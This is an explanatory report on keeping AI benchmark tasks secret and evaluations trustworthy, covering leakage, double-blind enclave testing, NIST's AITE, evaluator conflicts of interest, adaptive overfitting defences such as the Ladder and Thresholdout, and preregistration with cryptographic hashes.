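A leak can also hide the distortion that the suite was meant to find. Suppose a model solves 85% of the public tasks and 77% of the held-out ones, and a third of the held-out tasks leak. If the developer trains the next version until it solves all the leaked tasks, the held-out score rises by a third of the 23 points it had been missing, to almost 85%. The developer then looks honest because the gap between the public and held-out scores has disappeared.

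In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast AI tests with school exams. Pupils have limited memories and are unlikely to pass on many questions, but a developer's servers can store every question they receive. AI tests therefore need stricter secrecy than exams.

### From promises to encrypted hardware

The weakest protection is a developer's promise not to train on the tasks. Outsiders can't check whether the developer keeps it, and it may still allow other uses of the tasks, such as choosing between versions of a model.

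A contract can also forbid those other uses and require the developer not to log the prompts. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such arrangements have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, who include all three, are less confident and warn that private tasks could still enter later training data by accident.

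Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards exclude models that may already have seen the prompts through an API, according to Truong and colleagues. A company's first model therefore gets a clean test even if the company logs every prompt, but those tasks are no longer safe to use on its next model.

To keep the tasks off the developer's servers, a neutral third party can receive the model from the developer and the tasks from the evaluator, and run the test at its own site. With confidential computing, the test runs inside encrypted hardware, so neither the developer nor the evaluator gives anyone a readable copy of the model or the tasks.

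| Protection | How the tasks could still leak |
|---|---|
| Promise not to train | The developer breaks the promise |
| No-logging contract | The developer breaks the contract, or a faulty system keeps a copy |
| Neutral test site | The host loses or misuses the tasks |
| Confidential computing | The software has a flaw, or the cloud company and the chip maker collude |

### NIST's neutral test site

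NIST has long tested face-recognition software on data that companies never see, and any company may submit its software. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST often keeps the data secret even after a test ends, while publishing detailed reports on the results.

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, applies the same approach to general AI models. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their margins of error. NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases until it has hundreds of tests, but will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

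NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests. In the first, a model judges how many quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, appear in each of 641 images of measurements. In the second, it decides whether genetic variants have been identified correctly, using 10,000 images of small regions of the human genome. The third has 3,000 sets of video frames that may show a public safety emergency.

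By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* showed scores for only one model, an unnamed open-source example from 2025. Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.57. If that is the plain average of its false-alarm and miss rates, random guessing would have scored 0.50. The result shows that the testing system works, but it isn't evidence about any company's models.

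AITE also has no public suites that match its secret ones. Evaluators can use it to measure how well a model does on unfamiliar data, but they can't calculate the gap between public and secret scores. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar performance on other data or tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with inflated public scores can decline to take part.

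### How the double-blind pilot worked

Confidential computing uses processors that encrypt a program's memory while it runs. The protected area is called an enclave. The processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside.

Even with encryption, the software running on the processor could send the tasks elsewhere, so the evaluator needs to know which software it is. The processor therefore calculates a fingerprint of the software, which would change if anyone altered the code, and signs it with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Users can compare this fingerprint with that of software they have inspected and trust, a check known as attestation.

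In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried out the method on public material, running GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot Google DeepMind announced on August 27, 2026 was the first to protect one organisation's private model and another's private tasks at the same time.

Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

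Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and its own code.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off, but otherwise has no more control over it than the other.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks that it is running the expected software.
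4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its files through an encrypted connection and may black out any code it wants to keep secret.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the party or parties they agreed on.

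The code blacked out in step 5 might contain an instruction to copy the prompts. To prevent this, the designers use a program to check that every hidden passage uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the hidden code without reading it. This works because even a company's secret code is built from ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers.

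For AVERI's test, MLCommons provided prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve of its AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted them, decrypted the model's answers and graded the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

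### What the pilot did not show

The pilot fell short of its design, mostly in ways that required the evaluators to trust Google. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code stayed proprietary and nobody could check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code, although Google's build process had been validated. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

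These exceptions matter because the method assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against the enclave's users, as Trask and colleagues explain. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the company under test. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them. This protection is still much better than sending the prompts to Google as plain text. A developer could remove some of the doubt by using another company's cloud and an outside service to verify the attestation.

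The evaluator must also know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The procedure Trask and colleagues describe doesn't check this, so a developer could load a different version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves that addresses this problem by publishing signed results in a public registry, so users can verify they are dealing with a system that passed. Evaluators could also send some harmless, non-secret prompts to both the enclave model and the one customers use, and compare the answers.

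The pilot was a safety test and didn't check whether any of Gemini's scores were inflated. The participants published no score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot used a single processor, so it didn't show that the method works for the largest models, which need many. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as the next step, but say that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests down more than the hardware does.

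### Who owns the tasks

Encryption can't keep tasks secret from a developer that already owns them. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI owns all 300 of the FrontierMath problems it commissioned, including the 50 in the holdout. OpenAI receives those 50 without their solutions.

Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future.

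OpenAI reportedly agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but Epoch's written account mentions no such agreement. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, an advantage unavailable to competitors without access to them. If ten versions were equally good and each would solve 40% of such problems, luck alone would raise the best score on the 250 problems outside the holdout by up to about 5 points.

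The holdout is only a partial remedy. A developer with the 50 problems can try to solve them, and a set that small would probably not reveal even a 10-point distortion. Epoch was still finalising the holdout when it published its account, after the o3 announcement, so the holdout couldn't have been used to check o3's scores at launch. None of this is evidence that OpenAI misused the problems, but outsiders had little means of finding out whether it had.

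### Evaluators with something to sell

Keeping tasks away from developers gives more power to whoever holds them. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worry about companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models on private tests. Such a company has a reason to design tests that favor its clients' models. It might also reuse questions, unintentionally making a client's training data resemble the test. Scale built two of the most useful held-out suites, GSM1k and the one in SWE-Bench Pro, so this criticism applies to the evidence for held-out testing.

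Bansal and Maini also argue that an honest company could favour its clients by accident. If the same people write training data and grade tests, they may prefer models that learned from their own answers. To simulate this, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer 10,000 instructions, then trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged which copy responded better to 805 new prompts.

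GPT-4o chose its own student model 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that model 39.1% of the time. On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, the student model scored 1003 with GPT-4o as the judge and 959 with Claude as the judge.

The experiment shows that the choice of judge can change a close result, but it doesn't show that both judges were biased. Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but they calculated both figures by dividing the same disagreement over 93 responses by different totals. Perhaps only one judge favoured the model it had helped train. The experiment also used AI models in place of human graders. The problem mostly affects tests that rely on judgement, and matters much less when a task has one correct number as its answer, as in GSM1k.

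Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests. Maini also worked for DatologyAI, which curates training data. AVERI goes further and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the pilot, and that AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule that would let companies pay for audits but not choose the auditor.

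### Private tasks with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private, including its questions and answers, but publish its design, including what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American college admission test, as their model. The College Board keeps its current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They compare four AI evaluations with the SAT. NIST's face-recognition tests come fairly close to the ideal. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, publishes nearly everything and is easy to train on. Scale's SEAL hides its tasks well but gives outsiders less reason to trust it. Chatbot Arena gets fresh prompts from its users, but companies can optimize for its known scoring formula.

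The argument for secrecy draws on an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer pays a worker according to several measures of performance but doesn't reveal which will count most. The worker then has to make an effort on all of them. Similarly, a developer that knows a test will emphasise either algebra or geometry, but not which, has to prepare its model for both. However, openness may be better if the developer would use information about the test to make real improvements.

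Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and gives an advantage to people with privileged access, as FrontierMath's ownership did. They would counter contamination by continually adding new tasks. Their best evidence is the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, since outsiders could not check FrontierMath's private tasks in the same way. Others would hide the test's design as well as its tasks.

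Pairing a held-out suite with a public one partly addresses the case for openness. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and if the evaluators made both sets in the same way, faults in the public set suggest similar faults in the held-out one. But publishing detailed instructions for writing the tasks also helps developers train on similar ones, and a held-out suite may not detect this. Truong and colleagues say little about this problem.

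They also classify scoring rules inconsistently, as content in one place and as design in another. For programming tasks, it is probably best to split the rules, publishing the general principles of grading but keeping each task's grading script secret because it gives away much of the answer.

### What repeated scores reveal

Developers still see their scores even if the tasks never leave an enclave. A developer who tests a model, changes it and tests again learns whether the change helped on those particular tasks. After many rounds, the model may fit the held-out suite the same way it fits the public one.

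When the evaluator fixes the list of models before testing begins, the risk is small. For *n* tasks and *k* models, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within this distance of the model's accuracy on all such tasks:

√(ln(2*k*/0.05)/(2*n*))

For 1,000 tasks, the bound is 4.3 points for one model and 6.4 points for 100 models. The increase is only about 2 points because the bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. The bound is a little wider than the error bars in earlier calculations because it holds for any level of accuracy and doesn't assume a bell curve.

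The error can grow much faster when each submission responds to earlier scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a result by Blum and Hardt that the attainable inflation in scores grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to tasks. Even someone who knows nothing about the subject can use their method to inflate scores.

Suppose a suite has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An attacker submits a program that answers by an arbitrary rule, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It will score about 50%, but rarely exactly 50%. If it scores 51%, the attacker keeps the rule, and if it scores 49%, the attacker reverses every answer to get 51%. Rules adjusted this way score above 50% on this suite by an average of 1.3 points.

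Without needing to see any questions, the attacker repeats this with 100 different rules and then submits a program that takes a majority vote among them. The program will score about 60% on the suite but still only 50% on new questions. With 1,000 rules, it would score about 79% on the suite.

| Tasks in the suite | Error bound, one model | Error bound, 100 models fixed in advance | Average inflation from the attack with 100 rules |
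|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 29 points | 37 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |

A serious developer would not submit arbitrary answers, but ordinary development could have a milder version of the same effect. An engineer who tries many small changes and combines those that raise the held-out score is partly selecting changes that raised it only by chance.

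### Two ways to limit what scores reveal

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that limits what participants learn from each submission. It compares each new score with the same team's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a fixed increment. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that the change did not help enough.

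This defeats the attack with arbitrary rules. On 1,000 questions, such a rule rarely scores more than 3 points away from 50%. With a margin of 5 points, the leaderboard would almost always return the same number, and the attacker couldn't tell which rules to reverse. The margin also limits total feedback, because a score that has to improve by at least 5 points each time can rise no more than 20 times between 0 and 100%.

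The Ladder guarantees that each team's best published score stays close to the true accuracy of its best submission, even if the team adapts every submission to earlier scores. The guarantee doesn't cover the team's other submissions, and it requires many tasks. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number required grows roughly as *M*/ε³, where ε is the permitted error and *M* is the number of accounts a participant controls. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many tasks. If a company enters through ten accounts, evaluators need ten times as many, so they should treat subsidiaries and anonymous entries from one developer as a single participant.

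The reusable holdout, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses, fits held-out replication even more closely. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, was designed for researchers who explore one dataset and check their findings on another, the holdout. It compares the results on the two datasets. If they roughly agree, the researcher gets back only the first result, which they already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, the researcher gets the holdout result with random noise added. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so a researcher can't find its exact value by trial and error.

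An evaluator could treat the public suite as the first dataset. If a model scored 85% in public and 84% on the held-out suite, the evaluator would confirm the 85%. If it scored 77% on the held-out suite instead, the evaluator would publish something close to 77%. An honest developer would learn almost nothing about the secret tasks, however often its models were tested. This would work only if the suites were equally difficult or the evaluator used the adjusted gap.

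Thresholdout's guarantee covers a very large number of queries because the holdout only needs to grow with the logarithm of that number. It also needs to grow with the number of times a result crosses the threshold, because those crossings leak information about the holdout. The evaluator sets a limit on crossings and stops using the holdout when that limit is reached. The noise makes small gaps harder to detect.

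Neither method has become standard. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that benchmarks and competitions still mostly use an ordinary holdout.

### Why reuse did little harm on Kaggle

The best evidence on reuse comes from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit entries throughout a competition and see their scores on one hidden test set in a public ranking. The organisers then choose the winners using a second hidden set, which they use only once. A large drop from the first score to the second would suggest that participants had fitted their entries to the first set.

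*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) says that such comparisons frequently reveal significant overfitting, and cites individual competitions and discussions on Kaggle's forums. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) made the comparison systematically for 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Their study is the better guide to what usually happens, because people are more likely to discuss a competition in which the leaders' results fell sharply.

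Many specialists were surprised that the public ranking predicted the final one so well with thousands of teams taking part. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a paper in favour of competitions, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by this. On ImageNet, models also ranked in mostly the same order when tested on new photographs.

One explanation is that competitors' models resemble one another, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. If two models give the same answers to most questions, their scores are unlikely to differ much by chance, and testing both is not much riskier than testing one. Another explanation is the number of possible answers. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, while a wrong answer for an image that could belong to any of a thousand categories rules out only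 one category. Tests with free-form numerical answers should benefit even more than multiple-choice tests.

Reuse can be harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for the best training settings, which repeatedly score candidates on the same data. About 40% of the searches showed some sign of having fitted that data at the expense of new data.

Three features of the Kaggle study limit how far its results apply to language model evaluations. Its participants knew that the second test would decide the winners, so they gained nothing from an inflated public ranking, whereas AI companies compete for the public ranking itself. Kaggle also never gave participants the correct answers to the hidden set, so the study can't show what happens when tasks and answers leak into training data. Finally, the competitions often used large test sets, but many held-out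 suites for language models have a few hundred tasks or fewer. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) remarks that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand examples, which leaves little cause for concern when nobody adapts to earlier scores.

Evaluators with a suite of a thousand or more tasks should therefore worry more about the tasks reaching a developer's servers than about publishing an occasional score, but with only 50 tasks, both risks are serious.

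### When to retire and replace tasks

Hidden tasks lose their secrecy over time, so evaluators need to prepare replacements in advance. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating hidden tasks, generating new ones and limiting how often any model is exposed to them. MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve prompts for this purpose, and those reserves made the double-blind pilot possible.

The simplest way to prepare is to write several suites at once. An evaluator who needs 1,200 tasks a year could commission 4,800 together and divide them at random into four matching suites. But the last suite may be too easy by the time anyone uses it.

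Evaluators should also record which developers' servers have received each task. Once a task has gone to a company through an ordinary API, it no longer counts as held out for that company's later models, even under a no-logging contract. It may still be good for testing other companies' models. Evaluators can reuse a task for longer if it has only run inside an enclave or at a neutral site.

Testing a model on a mixture of used and new tasks can reveal unreported leaks. If the model does better on tasks its developer has previously received than on new ones, some of the used tasks have probably leaked. Models from other developers who never received the used tasks can serve as reference models. With 1,000 used tasks, 250 new ones and an accuracy of 80%, the smallest detectable advantage is about 8 percentage points before any adjustment. With 1,000 new tasks, it is 5 points.

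The evaluator should decide in advance when to retire a suite. Reasons could include a confirmed leak, reaching a fixed number of published scores, or, for a reusable holdout, using up its budget of threshold crossings. Without a rule, an evaluator may keep an old suite because a new one is expensive, or drop it when the results are inconvenient.

Retired tasks are most useful when they are made public, like the old editions of ArxivRollBench. Outsiders can then look for faulty tasks and recalculate old scores. This addresses part of the case for openness, but only after the results have had their effect. An evaluator can prove that it hasn't changed the tasks since the first test by publishing a cryptographic hash of the whole file beforehand. Releasing the tasks also shows developers what the next suite is likely to look like, so evaluators who plan to write more tasks by the same method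 may prefer to publish a random sample and give the rest to independent auditors.

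## Registering the analysis before the test

Secret tasks stop a developer from preparing for the test, but they leave the evaluator free to run the test several ways and report the most interesting result. Preregistration makes this much harder if the plan is specific and is registered before the evaluator has access to the model. The practice has a good but incomplete record in psychology, and hardly anyone has tested it on AI evaluations.

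### Whom the plan binds

An evaluator who finds no gap can change the prompt, drop some tasks as faulty or pick other reference models, and a gap may appear. Each change might be defensible by itself. A registered plan commits the evaluator to one choice for each of these before anyone knows which choice produces a gap.

A plan can also stop the developer from publishing only the best of many versions. A developer that approved the harness beforehand will struggle to blame it for a bad result.

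Registering the analysis doesn't affect training, and if the model is contaminated, it may make the public score look more trustworthy than it is. The plan is meant to prevent bias in the comparison between the two suites.

### The evidence from psychology

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data, so publication doesn't depend on a positive result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

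The researchers chose the format themselves, so this comparison was not an experiment. They may have used the format for hypotheses they doubted, and many of the Registered Reports were replications of earlier work. The format also changes several things at once, including early review and near-certain publication, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the fixed analysis. Still, the 96% confirmation rate in the ordinary papers is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed 96% power to confirm that many, and psychology experiments rarely have power close to that.

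Preregistration without the review is weaker. Maziarz reviews the evidence on whether researchers follow their plans in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* One study found that about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report all their planned hypotheses. Another compared 300 papers with their plans and found that the plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed departures were frequent. In a third, only one of 27 studies disclosed every departure from its plan.

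Researchers sometimes depart from a registered plan for good reason, such as a mistake in the plan, and sometimes because they didn't anticipate a decision. Observers who followed a Dutch clinical trial found that the researchers made some choices without considering any alternative, so they could not have registered those choices in advance. Detailed plans seem to help, since field experiments in economics showed fewer signs of p-hacking when their analysis plans were sufficiently detailed.

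Maziarz's own objection would apply even to a perfect plan that everyone followed. Journals reward results that contradict earlier ones, and results often depend on small design choices. Researchers can therefore pick a design that is likely to produce a novel result, register it and carry it out faithfully. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". Together, the studies would give a misleading picture even though each was sound by itself.

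An AI evaluator could read earlier results and register whichever prompt tends to produce large gaps. One remedy is to register several prompts and a rule for combining their results, then report all the results. Vaccaro recommends this for experiments on AI agents.

### What people have proposed and tried for AI

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer the most complete procedure for AI evaluations. It has six phases:

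1. State the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the test methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately.
4. Run pilot tests, then collect and clean the full data.
5. Explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, explain any departures and file the final report next to the plan.

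The fifth phase tells evaluators to look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. They must explain the change later, but in a dispute over a company's score it would be safer to run the registered analysis first and explore afterwards.

Carro and colleagues have applied the procedure only to five published studies, in retrospect, and to one hypothetical case. These applications show that the forms can accommodate different kinds of evaluation, but not that they change what evaluators do. Its designers say the procedure is a poor fit for routine tests with settled methods and for very short timelines, which tests in the last days before a model's release may well have. The UK's AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration, but Carro and colleagues note that such accounts give few details of how to do it.

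Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments, such as testing whether a model's estimates drift towards a number it has just seen. To show the need for it, Vaccaro ran that experiment in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the estimates moved strongly towards the number, were unaffected by it or moved away from it. A researcher could have picked three models with matching results and presented them as a robustness check.

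Researchers who use the template record the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for refused or garbled answers, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They may adapt the design if they register the rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The simulation is good evidence that the problem exists, but Vaccaro doesn't report a trial of the template.

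In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) observed people using a preregistration plan. Their form has two parts. Researchers complete the first before training a model, stating what the model will predict and how they will measure success. They complete the second after choosing a final model but before testing it.

Six doctoral students used the form in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The survey offered 12 possible outcomes to predict, which left plenty of room to choose a convenient one. The form constrained some decisions. One student, for example, came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Five of the six students saw benefits in the approach.

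The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again, even though they had just filled in a form meant to prevent this. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the form reduces bias, but it suggests that a form won't work for people who haven't understood its purpose.

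Machine learning has also tried something like Registered Reports. At NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, reviewers assessed papers before the authors ran their experiments. Hofman and colleagues consider this harder to organise than simple registration, because it needs qualified reviewers.

### How much analysis choices moved GSM1k's results

Standard benchmarks leave fewer analysis choices open than behavioural experiments do, but GSM1k shows that the remaining choices can matter a great deal. In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that models scored up to 13 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. In their November revision, the largest drop was 8 points. Scale's web summary of the work still gives the older figure.

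The model with the 13-point drop was Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, and its gap shrank from 13.4 points to 7.2. The revised paper doesn't explain the change, but at least two differences from the first version could matter. The earlier runs used the harness's default limit of 256 tokens per answer, which cut some models off before they finished reasoning, and the later runs allowed 1,000. GSM1k also shrank from 1,250 problems to 1,205.

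The smaller suite can't explain most of the change. Even if Zhang and colleagues simply removed 45 problems and the model had failed all of them, its GSM1k score would have risen by less than 3 points, while its gap narrowed by 6.2.

The token limit is a more likely cause. The revised paper contains a chart that seems to show scores from earlier runs. In the chart, Xwin-Math-7B scores 52.9% on GSM8K and 42.8% on GSM1k, but in the paper's table it scores 55.2% and 49.2%. The GSM8K problems had not changed, so the difference must come from how the model was run. If the GSM1k problems needed slightly longer answers, a tight limit would have lowered scores more on GSM1k than on GSM8K and widened the gap.

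The prompt mattered too. Zhang and colleagues ran all 63 models with two prompts, one containing worked examples from GSM8K and the other containing examples from elsewhere. In May they had found that the second prompt reduced the gap by about 1 point on average, and suggested that GSM8K examples might trigger a model's memory of the test. For individual models, the prompt could change the verdict:

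| Model | Gap with GSM8K examples | Gap with other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Seventeen models had a gap more than 1.96 standard errors above zero with the first prompt, and 12 did with the second. Only five models passed that threshold with both prompts. Some of the others were close to it and could easily have fallen on either side, but an evaluator free to choose a prompt for each model could have flagged 24 models in total.

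DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K score also rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the second prompt, so the first prompt had probably caused problems with the format of its answers.

Even the meaning of "significant" was open to interpretation. The revised paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test, which checks for a gap in one direction only. Counting the p-values below 0.05 for the first prompt gives 22 positive gaps instead of 17.

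The scoring rule had less effect on the gaps than on the scores. When people, rather than software, extracted Claude 3 Opus's answers, its GSM8K score rose from 80.2% to 95.5%. Its GSM1k score rose almost as much, so the gap moved only from −2.3 points to 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues published the results for both prompts and argue that the same model families look overfitted either way. Readers can check this because the tables are complete. If the paper had included only one prompt, nobody outside Scale could have known how many of the individual verdicts depended on the choice of prompt.

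### A registration for a held-out test

The example below is for an imaginary comparison of 1,200 public tasks with 1,200 held-out ones. It draws on the AI templates and on the problems with GSM1k.

| Item | What the evaluator registers |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the dates of the test. If the version changes midway, the test starts again. |
| Tasks | Every task in both suites, with a hash of the held-out file |
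| Harness | The software version, full prompts, worked examples and tools, identical for both suites and all models |
| Attempts | One per task. The evaluator repeats an attempt only after a server error, at most three times. |
| Budget | 16,000 tokens per answer. If any model hits the limit on more than 2% of either suite, the evaluator doubles it and reruns every model. |
| Scoring | The grading scripts. Two people who don't know the model or the suite settle unclear answers. |
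| Exclusions | Only tasks that reviewers reject before the first run. Refusals and unfinished answers count as failures. |
| Reference models | Five named models that finished training before the public suite appeared, and a named substitute |
| Main result | The adjusted gap in percentage points, by simple subtraction |
| Flag | An adjusted gap more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction |
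| Clearance | A 90% interval that lies entirely within 4 points of zero |
| Earlier contact | Every previous run of these models on either suite, including abandoned ones |
| Publication | Both scores for every model, the adjusted gap, its interval and all departures, within 60 days, whatever the result |

Suppose the models solve about 80% of the tasks, the tasks are independent, and any two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the adjusted gap is then about 1.3 points. The evaluator would flag a gap above 2.5 points, clear the developer if the gap was below 1.9, and report anything in between as inconclusive. The developer can see all this, and object to the rule, before it knows the result.

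The rule for the token budget would have dealt with GSM1k's problem. Evaluators can decide in advance what to do if answers get cut off. For faults nobody foresaw, they should report the registered analysis first and the corrected one beside it.

The promise to publish matters as much as the statistics. Without it, an evaluator could register ten tests and release only the two that showed an effect. Zhang and colleagues made a related promise to release GSM1k on a fixed date or once three unrelated open models reached 95% on it, whichever came first. They moved the date from the end of 2025 to June 2025 between the two versions of the paper. That change favoured openness, but a developer or evaluator could just as easily delay a release, so such promises need a dated record too.

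### Committing to secret tasks with a hash

A public plan can't include the secret tasks, but it can include a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and with SHA-256, a common standard, it is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

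The evaluator puts the tasks, answers and grading scripts into one file, adds a long random string and publishes the file's hash with the plan. After the test, an auditor who receives the file can recalculate the hash. If it matches, the evaluator hasn't swapped hard tasks for easy ones, or corrected any answers, since registration.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a file contained a particular short question could hash that question and check for a match. This is unlikely to work on a file of 1,200 tasks, but it is a real risk if the evaluator hashes each task separately. Separate hashes let the evaluator reveal one disputed task and prove that it belonged to the suite while keeping the rest secret.

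The same method works for the analysis plan. A developer who learned which public suite was under scrutiny could train on similar tasks. An evaluator who wants to avoid this can publish only the plan's hash, which commits the evaluator to the plan without revealing it.

An evaluator could still cheat by preparing ten task files, publishing ten hashes and later revealing only the file that produced a gap. The registry should therefore show every entry from the same evaluator, and each plan should name exactly one file. A hash also can't prove that the evaluator used that file in the test. If the test runs in an enclave, the enclave can calculate the hash of the tasks it loads and include that hash in the signed results.

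Someone outside the team has to date the analysis plan. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan in a code repository, which is easy because most machine-learning teams already use one. But the person who saves a file there can usually set its date by hand, so an outside registry is better evidence that the plan came before the test.

### Why registration must come before access

A psychologist who wants to register a plan after seeing the results must first run a whole study in secret, but an AI evaluator can rehearse a test of short questions in an afternoon, for a few dollars, and leave no public trace. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to require it, because expense no longer discourages people from trying one version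 after another. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones.

Suppose an evaluator privately tries five prompts on a model with no real gap, and each prompt has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, at least one prompt would produce a false alarm 23% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the prompts share the same tasks, but still above the 5% stated in the registered plan.

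Even when the held-out tasks are locked away, an evaluator with access to the model can try many prompts on the public suite and register the one with the highest score. Part of that prompt's advantage will be luck, as it is when choosing the best of many model versions, so the choice alone creates a gap between the public and held-out scores. The evaluator should therefore register the plan before getting any access to the model under test, and can debug the harness on other models.

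When a model is already on sale, nobody can prove that the evaluator has never used it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they haven't started collecting data, but this only makes the consequences worse if they are caught lying. A held-out suite allows a stronger check, because an independent custodian can withhold the tasks until the plan is registered. This at least prevents the evaluator from testing the model on those tasks beforehand. The evaluator should also disclose every earlier run on the public tasks.

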